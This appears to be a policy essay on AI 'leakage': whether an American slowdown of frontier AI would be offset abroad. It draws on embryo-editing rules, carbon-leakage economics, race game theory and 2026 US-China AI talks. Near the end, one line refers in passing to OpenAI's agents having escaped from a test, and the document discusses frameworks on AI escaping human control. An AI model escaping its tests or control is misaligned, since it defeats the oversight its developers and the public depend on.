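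The earlier rules barely delayed the first gene-edited children, who were born only six years after researchers showed how to direct CRISPR to a chosen DNA sequence. The reaction afterwards seems to have worked better, as nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since 2019. He Jiankui's results also gave others little reason to copy him, because the edits were uneven and had no clear medical benefit.

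Preventive, a San Francisco start-up working on embryo editing, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from backers including Sam Altman, 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026) reports. American law makes it practically impossible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because Congress forbids the drug regulator to consider applications. Preventive reportedly looked at the United Arab Emirates as an alternative, and another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, looked at Honduras.

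So far this search has produced little. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money and closed. Manhattan Genomics dissolved after its founders fell out over where to operate, according to 凤凰网. One of them, Cathy Tie, founded Origin Genomics in March 2026, which is testing its technique in New York City (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Since privately funded laboratory work is legal there, a company like this would need to go abroad only for the pregnancies. Parents could travel too, as many already do for other fertility treatments, so leakage could grow quickly if the technique became safe and people wanted it.

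### What AI shares with these cases

Withdrawing public grants would hardly slow frontier AI developers, because they rely on private money. A brake on AI would have to restrict the work itself, as Germany's stem cell rules did. German scientists' share of papers on human embryonic stem cells was only about half their share in two comparison fields. Strict national rules can therefore greatly reduce a country's own research, while permissive countries take a larger part of the field.

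AI also resembles stem cell research in depending on a few skilled teams and on materials that can be shared across borders. Two thirds of the early stem cell papers used cell lines from Wisconsin, much as developers around the world now build on open-weight models. But frontier AI needs far more money than a good stem cell laboratory, which needed only some recruits, a grant and a supply of cells. The $30 million that Preventive raised would pay for about a quarter of the chip time in a single training run of 10²⁶ operations. High costs make frontier AI much less likely than stem cell research to move to a small permissive country, but they do less to prevent a move to China, which already has the teams and many of the chips.

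Restricted research is more likely to move abroad when demand for it is strong. AI developers have paying customers, and governments expect economic and military advantages from being ahead. Human cloning created no such pressure, because no company lost customers by refusing to do it and no government saw a rival's clones as a security threat. If officials abroad saw an opening in stem cells when America hesitated, they would see a much larger one in AI.

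People who think it is wrong to clone a child object wherever it happens, and they gain nothing if their own country does it first. But many people who fear advanced AI would fear it more in a rival's hands, so that fear can lead them to support either a slowdown or a race. AI also has no obvious equivalent of Yamanaka's cells, because specialised systems could do only some of the work that people want from general AI.

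The rules on embryos are also easier to apply than rules on AI. Many countries let scientists edit an embryo in a dish but forbid them to start a pregnancy, which nobody does by accident and which soon produces visible evidence. A dangerous AI capability can exist as soon as training ends, with no visible sign outside the data centre.

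## What carbon leakage shows about rules that stop at a border

Nobody has measured how much the restrictions in biology delayed results worldwide. Climate economists have better data on a similar question. When a country taxes carbon dioxide, its own emissions fall, but emissions abroad rise and offset part of the reduction. Economists call this carbon leakage, and they calculate its rate by dividing the rise abroad by the fall at home. The leakage rate for AI compares months of delay instead of emissions.

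### How emissions leak

Suppose a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 million tonnes a year. The tax raises costs for the country's steelmakers, so foreign rivals win some of their customers and emit 6 million tonnes more. A cement company builds its next plant abroad, which adds 2 million tonnes. The country also burns less coal and gas, so world fuel prices fall and buyers elsewhere burn more, which adds 8 million tonnes. These increases total 16 million tonnes, so the leakage rate is 16% and world emissions fall by 84 million tonnes.

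Cheaper fuel may be the most important of these channels. Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, built one simple model in which countries compete to sell energy-intensive goods and another in which they share a world fuel market. The fuel-market model better matched the pattern of results in large economic simulations. Its leakage rate is

L = 1 − ψ / (ψ + (1 − θ)m)

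where θ is the taxing countries' share of the world economy. When the price of fuel falls by 1%, producers supply ψ% less and users in other countries burn m% more. With ψ = 2 and m = 0.5, the leakage rate is 16% if the taxing countries make up a quarter of the world economy and 11% if they make up half. But if producers hardly cut supply when the price falls, so that ψ = 0.1, even countries that make up half the world economy leak 71%.

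AI chips resemble this last case in the short run, because chip factories take years to build and their owners want to keep them busy. Most chips that American developers stopped buying would probably go to other customers at a lower price. Export controls could keep those chips from Chinese developers, whereas a country that burns less coal usually can't choose who burns the rest.

### Pollution havens

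Economists use the term "pollution haven effect" for the claim that stricter environmental rules make a country less competitive in dirty industries. The pollution haven hypothesis goes further and predicts that, as trade becomes cheaper, these industries will concentrate in the countries with the weakest rules. Researchers have generally found the effect but no clear evidence for the hypothesis. Complying with environmental rules is only one of many costs, and a steelworks also needs capital, skilled workers and reliable power.

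Leakage is hard to measure. ProMarket's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026) points out that governments tighten rules when pollution rises, so a country may have strict rules because its dirty industries are thriving. National trade totals can also hide large changes in a few industries.

Levinson and Taylor (2004), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, tried to correct for such problems. They studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. In the 20 hardest-hit industries, they attributed to regulation an increase in net imports equal to more than half of the total growth in trade.

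AI rules could likewise have a measurable effect without creating a haven, although a strict limit on research would make AI companies more like the 20 hardest-hit industries.

### Predictions and measurements

Most estimates of carbon leakage come from simulations of the world economy. In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, Branger and Quirion (2013) collected 310 estimates from 25 studies. Some of the simulations included a border charge, which makes importers pay for the carbon that foreign factories emitted to make the imported goods.

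| Leakage rate | Without a border charge | With a border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 14% | 6% |
| Typical range | 5% to 25% | −5% to 15% |
| Lowest and highest | 2% to 41% | −41% to 27% |

A border charge lowered the leakage rate by six percentage points, with other assumptions held constant. Leakage was also lower when more countries took part, and higher when they cut emissions more deeply.

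Researchers who looked for leakage in actual trade have reached conflicting results. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, studied the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for most rich countries. They calculated the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods that each pair of countries traded, then compared trade between countries with and without binding limits, adjusting for the fact that countries had chosen whether to commit. The limits raised the carbon embodied in committed countries' imports from uncommitted countries by about 8%, partly because the imported goods became about 3% more carbon-intensive.

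A leakage rate compares the rise in emissions abroad with the cut at home, so an 8% rise in imported carbon doesn't mean a leakage rate of 8%. More worryingly, Felbermayr (2018) reported that the protocol had reduced emissions within the committed countries but not their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods. If so, imports offset much of the apparent progress.

By contrast, *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage from the EU's emissions market. Since 2005, large European emitters have had to surrender a tradable permit for every tonne they emit, and the EU limits the number of permits. Naegele and Zaklan compared industries using four measures of how strict the policy was for each. Imports did not grow more where carbon costs were higher. Those costs ranged from 0.1% to 50% of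 a product's price in their preliminary data, which was enough variation for a large effect to show up.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* describes a study in which carbon taxes began to reduce a country's domestic emissions about three years after they were introduced. The country's footprint fell by less, and the estimate was too imprecise to show that it fell at all. The researchers interpret this as evidence of leakage, although they did not directly measure emissions in other countries. Caron (2022) reviews both simulations and measurements in *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage*, whose subtitle gives the answer as "some, but not too much, probably".

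### Why measured leakage was low

To protect the industries most likely to leave, the EU gives each industry free permits according to its risk of leakage (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis, 2024, *A positive trade-off*). A steelmaker with free permits still has a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell any permits it doesn't need. But the permits spare it most of the cost, and it would normally lose them if it closed the plant.

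Permits were also cheap for most of the market's first decade because the EU had issued too many. Prices have risen sharply since 2018, so studies of the early years can't show how companies react to a high carbon price.

*Carbon Leakage, Consumption, and Trade* (Grubb, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) also concludes that researchers have found no evidence of leakage caused by climate policy, partly because governments shielded the key industries. It warns that this protection is incompatible with very deep emissions cuts, since industrial production accounts for about 40% of the world's emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

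Grubb and colleagues add that the net emissions embodied in rich countries' imports from poorer countries peaked in 2006 and had fallen below their 2000 level by 2019, mainly because producers emitted less carbon per unit of traded goods. These totals include trade unrelated to climate policy, so they don't measure leakage, but they do contradict the impression that rich countries cut emissions only by moving factories abroad.

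AI laws have likewise been too mild so far to show how developers would react to a strict limit. A government could copy Europe's way of preventing carbon leakage and exempt the developers most likely to leave, but those might be the ones at the frontier, and exempting them would defeat the purpose of a brake.

### Clean technology that spreads

A carbon tax can also reduce emissions abroad. If it prompts companies to invent ways of saving energy, foreign companies may adopt those methods. In the earlier example, if foreign factories cut their emissions by 20 million tonnes this way, that would more than offset the 16 million tonnes that leaked. World emissions would then fall by 104 million tonnes, and the leakage rate would be −4%. Abiri credits a California rule on zero-emission vehicles with starting the electric car revolution, which has since spread far beyond the state.

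Gerlagh and Kuik added the spread of technology between countries to a large simulation of the Kyoto Protocol. Without it, leakage was 13.8% if the United States and Australia took part and 16.8% if they didn't. Leakage fell to zero when new technology that other countries could freely use accounted for 20% to 30% of the shift away from fossil fuels. The simulation shows that the spread of technology could eliminate leakage, but Gerlagh and Kuik assumed the rate of spread rather than measuring it.

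For AI, the same process could work in the opposite direction, because a limit on compute could prompt chip-saving methods that speed up developers outside the limit. Safety techniques are a closer equivalent of clean technology, but they make a follower's models safer without delaying them. To delay the follower as well as the leader, a brake would have to reduce what the follower learns from the leader, as *America First* predicts an American slowdown would.

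### The EU's border charge

In January 2026 the EU's border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, came into full force. Companies that import steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in producing them. The certificates cost as much as EU permits, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. This gives other governments a reason to set their own carbon price, because they would collect the money instead of the EU. As the charge takes effect, the EU is phasing out free permits for the same industries by 2034.

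Trade data can't yet show much about the charge's effect, so most of the evidence still comes from simulations. Importers won't buy the first certificates, which cover goods imported in 2026, until February 2027, and European producers lost just 2.5% of their free permits in the first year. Clausing and colleagues (2025) modelled the steel and aluminium markets and found that carbon taxes without a border charge reduce world supply and raise world prices, which helps foreign producers that pay no tax. Because China dominates both metals, they also modelled a coalition in which China joins the EU and Britain.

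The charge applies only to goods sold in the EU. It doesn't protect European companies' sales elsewhere or stop other countries from burning the fuel that Europe no longer buys. An equivalent AI rule would admit models to a market only if their developers followed that market's limits everywhere. It would have the same weakness with Chinese developers that sell mostly at home.

### Adding up tonnes and finding the leader

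Carbon leakage is a poor guide to the size of AI leakage, because emissions add up across countries while the AI frontier depends only on whoever is furthest ahead. Twenty small countries that each emit a million tonnes more undo 20 million tonnes of cuts made elsewhere. But if the leading AI developers halt for a year while twenty developers three years behind them double their spending, progress at the frontier is still delayed by a year unless one of the twenty catches up.

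One strong follower, however, can undo nearly all of the delay. Suppose the other developers halt for a year while a single developer, a month behind them, keeps advancing at the leaders' full speed. The frontier then arrives only a month late. Because 11 of the 12 months of delay are lost, the leakage rate is 92%, even if that developer has a small share of the world's AI business. An average carbon leakage rate of 14% therefore can't be used to estimate how much of an AI brake's delay would survive.

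Each additional country that taxes carbon removes some emissions and leaves fewer places for them to go, but a country that joins an AI brake lengthens the delay only if one of its developers would otherwise have reached the frontier before the brake ended. An agreement between the United States and China could, for several years, cover every developer able to reach the frontier, while an agreement among fifty other countries might not delay the frontier at all.

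Carbon also differs from AI in that a tonne of emissions has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, while most governments care who builds the most capable AI. If a steelworks moves abroad without changing its emissions, its old country loses jobs, but the atmosphere is no worse off.

### Taxes and permits for AI

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on data centres could cause leakage, with companies training and running their models in another state or country. They suggest that governments adopt such taxes together. They also consider taxing the use of AI, which would be less likely to leak because customers are harder to move than computers. But a tax on tokens, for example, would mostly not fall on the development of new models. It would affect the frontier only indirectly, by reducing developers' revenue.

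A modest electricity tax on data centres would hardly slow research, even if no data centres moved to avoid it. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A B300 chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 16 cents an hour, or 4% of the $4 hourly rent assumed earlier. A tax that raised electricity prices by a quarter would make compute 1% more expensive and slow research by about 0.5% under the square-root rule.

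A carbon price could still influence where companies build new data centres, as INFRAS expects in its study of carbon prices and AI data centres. Most AI compute is already in the United States and China, which have weaker climate policies than the EU. Since researchers can work far from their chips, a country can lose a data centre without losing its place at the frontier.

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes permits modelled on the EU's emissions market, where covered emissions have fallen by about 47%. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and developers would trade permits. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Christoph warns against taking the comparison too far, because "compute is not harm" and developers could split up their runs to avoid the rules.

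Trading permits creates another problem if the aim is to delay the frontier. In a carbon market, it doesn't matter which company emits the permitted tonnes. Suppose five AI developers each use 20 units of compute and a regulator cuts the total to 50. The richest developer could buy permits for its usual 20 and leave 30 for the other four. Total compute would halve, but the frontier might hardly slow. A limit on each developer, such as the one Larsen and Dean propose, would prevent this.

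### Rules in one country

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper, warns that regulation could be counterproductive if it drove companies to places with lighter rules. Carbon leakage can exceed 100% for a similar reason. Gerlagh and Kuik cite an extreme simulation in which production moved to less energy-efficient countries and leakage reached 115%. If AI research moved to a country with weaker safety rules, developers there might reach the same capabilities at nearly the same time, but with less care.

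*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns that overly strict and broad British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing the risk to the world. Britain's carbon cuts lower the world total at least a little, but a British limit on AI would delay the frontier only if the leading developers depended on work done in Britain, as Google DeepMind may. Britain could still use its rules to protect its own citizens.

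Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, argue that governments face a trade-off. Companies that can choose between jurisdictions may go where the rules suit them best, but if every government imposes its own rules on them, they face conflicting demands. Lancieri and colleagues expect this trade-off to push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. Such a club could stop companies from playing its members off against each other, but it would delay the frontier only while every developer outside it remained behind.

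## Whether China would race ahead or also hold back

China is the only country outside the United States whose developers could soon reach the frontier, so the effect of a long American slowdown depends largely on how China responds. In the earlier example, a three-year halt delays the frontier by 21.5 months if Chinese developers carry on as before, by 12.5 months if Beijing speeds them up by half, and by the full 36 months if they halt too and no developer in a third country catches up.

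### Three kinds of rival

Game theorists study such choices by giving each outcome a payoff, a number that shows how much one side values it. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for China.

| Outcome | Determined racer | Willing partner | Fearful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| America holds back, China races | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
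| America races, China holds back | 1 | 1 | −6 |

A determined racer does better by racing, whether America races or holds back. If America has the same payoffs, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 2 each, although each would prefer the 3 it would get if both held back.

If China is a willing partner, it prefers to do what America does. When it can see that American developers have slowed down, it slows down too, and the whole American delay becomes a worldwide one. But China gains nothing by stopping alone, and if neither country wants to go first, both may keep racing.

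A fearful rival would also like both countries to hold back, but it dreads stopping while America secretly carries on. Suppose it can't see inside American data centres and believes there is a probability p that the American slowdown is genuine. Holding back is then worth 4p − 6(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so it holds back only if p is above 89%. A willing partner that was equally unable to check would hold back if p were above 50%.

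Inspections could therefore stop a fearful rival from racing but would not dissuade a determined one. All three kinds of rival race while America is racing, so we can't tell from China's present behaviour which kind it is.

### How fear makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

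If two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would do better by cutting its own safety enough to win.

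Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead, while diplomacy might reduce the enmity. These aims can conflict, because chip controls that lengthen the lead may also convince Beijing that America wants to keep China down.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know how skilled they and their rivals are. For two teams with maximum enmity and random skill levels between 0 and 1, the researchers' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if the teams know neither skill level. If they know both, the average chance rises to 67%, because a leader that can see it is only slightly ahead cuts safety sharply. This is a reason to worry about public rankings of models, which show teams how capable their rivals are, but not about inspections, which can reassure a team by showing that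 its rival has stopped.

### Signs that China would race

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. Chan of Brookings told Congress that robots and other physical uses of AI are a key target of China's new $138 billion state venture fund, and compared the country's push for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people.

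Chinese leaders showed no interest in slowing down in July 2026, when employees of American AI companies asked the US government to help pace the industry. That month, President Xi Jinping launched an AI organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, a belief that would give them little reason to support a mutual slowdown.

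China's foreign ministry called Amodei's September essay fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times accused him of hiding a plan to contain China behind concern for safety. In the same newspaper, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

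Historical memory may add to the fear. openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* links Chinese attitudes to the Century of Humiliation, the period of foreign domination that began with the Opium Wars. When the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, the word recalled those wars. A country with this history might race hard without wanting to dominate anyone, but its rivals would have trouble telling whether it wanted dominance.

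### Signs that China might hold back

Chan says that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, as the national "AI Plus" programme sets out, and are not aiming for AGI. Existing models can do much of this, so stopping at today's frontier would cost China less of what its officials want than talk of a race implies. But this preference may partly reflect a shortage of chips, which gives the government good reason to favour applications that need little computing power. It might become more ambitious if Chinese companies had more chips.

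China also regulates its AI developers more tightly than the United States does. Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, although Hajdari notes that the rules don't cover later changes to a model. These reviews show that the state can make its companies wait, but they slow releases rather than research, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company does not offer to the public.

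Chinese safety documents increasingly discuss AI that escapes human control. The second version of the government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework*, released in September 2025, made preventing this one of its principles. Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that lists loss of control among the most serious risks. Under that framework, developers should suspend development or deployment of a model that crosses a red line. Both frameworks are voluntary, but a Chinese official who wanted to justify a slowdown could probably cite them instead of relying on Anthropic's arguments.

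Public opinion probably matters less. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found the Chinese public and policymakers highly optimistic about AI. But fear of unemployment is growing and has probably reached senior Communist Party officials, according to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. That could lead Beijing to restrict how employers use AI, which need not slow the training of better models.

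*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), found that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of pacing AI development but had not rejected it. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. In private, some influential policy experts said they were increasingly concerned about the risks of frontier AI and interested in pacing as one response.

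Sheehan and Zhuang also argue that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei described China and only touched on the idea of slowing down, so they disagree with observers who took the attacks as a refusal to cooperate. The timing supports their reading. Altman, Anthropic executives and the employees who appealed to Washington had all raised the possibility of a deliberate slowdown in June and July, and no Chinese official had objected. Officials attacked when Amodei combined the idea with tighter chip controls and a warning about the Chinese Communist Party. The comparison is imperfect because his September call was also far more prominent. Private conversations with experts are also a limited guide to what the leadership would decide.

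### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting made the discussion more pragmatic, but the two leaders signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, Chinese and American trade negotiators held the first dialogue on AI under their existing trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported by 凤凰网.

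Xi then made a state visit to Washington. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump said on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But Xi used the visit to urge safeguards, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit itself ended without a formal agreement on AI.

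王智远 (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, connects the incident channel with a near miss that CNN reported a week earlier. During the American conflict with Iran that spring, US military analysts received a report from an AI chatbot that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to intercept the ship when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. Neither government has linked the two events, so the connection is a guess. But a hotline suits accidents like this much better than it suits an agreement about the speed of research.

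The channel is still mostly a plan. 王智远 notes that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. By 17 November they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking but still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

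On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the wider summit there, Trump opposed global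 rules that might constrain AI.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. The official Chinese account mentions no such agreement, and nobody has published its terms. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

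The American and Chinese governments have announced nothing that slows developers in either country, so their contacts have not yet changed how much Chinese developers would offset an American delay. The contacts could matter later. If a Chinese model escaped from a test as OpenAI's agents did, a working channel would give both governments evidence of danger that did not come from a rival company's chief executive. Experts who had already compared testing methods would also find it easier to agree on how to verify a slowdown.

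### A deal that leaves China second

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, whatever the evidence of danger. Amodei's plan has this weakness because it seeks coordination with China while keeping the export controls that hold China back. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" China to obtain a deal that slows both countries. Limits on the chip trade are the obvious tool because Washington can tighten or relax them.

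The payoffs for a determined racer show how such a threat could work. If America holds back, China gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. A penalty of 2 for racing would lower the 4 to 2, making holding back the better choice. But if Washington imposed the same penalty whatever China did, China would get 2 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it would still race. The threat works only if Beijing believes that restraint would spare it the penalty.

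The United States has not made such an offer. 王智远 reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda in September. The government tightened them in November. China can also make threats. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs, and the two countries were still discussing supplies at the September summit (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Chip controls have done little so far to lengthen China's lag, so Beijing may think it can tolerate more of them. If China is a fearful rival, new threats may also strengthen its belief that America is trying to win rather than to slow down.

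A deal could delay the frontier even if it let China catch up with America. If both countries agreed for three years not to train any model stronger than the best American one, Chinese developers could spend the first seven months or more catching up, and the frontier would still be delayed by the full three years. Even if China raced for a year before joining a three-year American halt, it would advance the frontier by only about 2.5 months, leaving a delay of 33.5 months. Either result could be acceptable to someone who wants more time before advanced AI arrives, but not to someone who mainly wants America to stay ahead. Washington may therefore find it hardest to offer the terms that China would find most acceptable.

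### Telling restraint from talk

China gives up little by calling for restraint while it is behind, as Xi does when he calls for human control of AI. A limit set at the level of the best American model might not affect any Chinese developer for about a year, and an American slowdown would help Chinese developers catch up. China also gives up little by making hostile statements. When the foreign ministry attacked an essay by the head of a company, it was not turning down an actual offer.

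China might become more willing to restrain its AI developers as it catches up, if its past pattern of regulation holds. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Beijing shifts between control and growth according to how strong it thinks its technology and economy are. Its recent rules fit this account. It imposed strict rules on recommendation algorithms when its technology companies looked powerful, then softened its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how far behind those companies were. But these rules mostly protected political control at home, and none of them required China to give up a lead over the United States.

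Actions that cost China something would be better evidence than statements, although most of them could have other explanations.

| Observable act | What it would cost | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company holds back a finished model because it is unsafe | Customers and revenue | The model performs badly |
| The government requires approval before large training runs | Months of research | A wish for political control |
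| Companies move chips from research to serving users | Slower progress | Rising demand |
| Foreign inspectors may check large data centres | Commercial and military secrets | Important work happens elsewhere |
| Developers catch up with a halted America and then stop | The chance to lead | They can't go further |

The late arrival of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 would be weak evidence of restraint, because the company was short of chips and had trouble distilling American models. A decision to wait by a company with enough chips and a finished model would be much stronger evidence. A national project that pooled chips from several companies would be a sign of racing, especially if it began soon after an American slowdown.

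Even a China willing to hold back would do few of these things while America was racing, so their absence today doesn't show that it would refuse. A short American halt would be a better test. If American developers had a seven-month lead and all stopped for three months, they would still be about four months ahead when they restarted, and the frontier would be three months late whatever China did. Three months may be too short to see a change in Chinese research, but it is long enough for Beijing to order a matching halt or let inspectors into its data centres.
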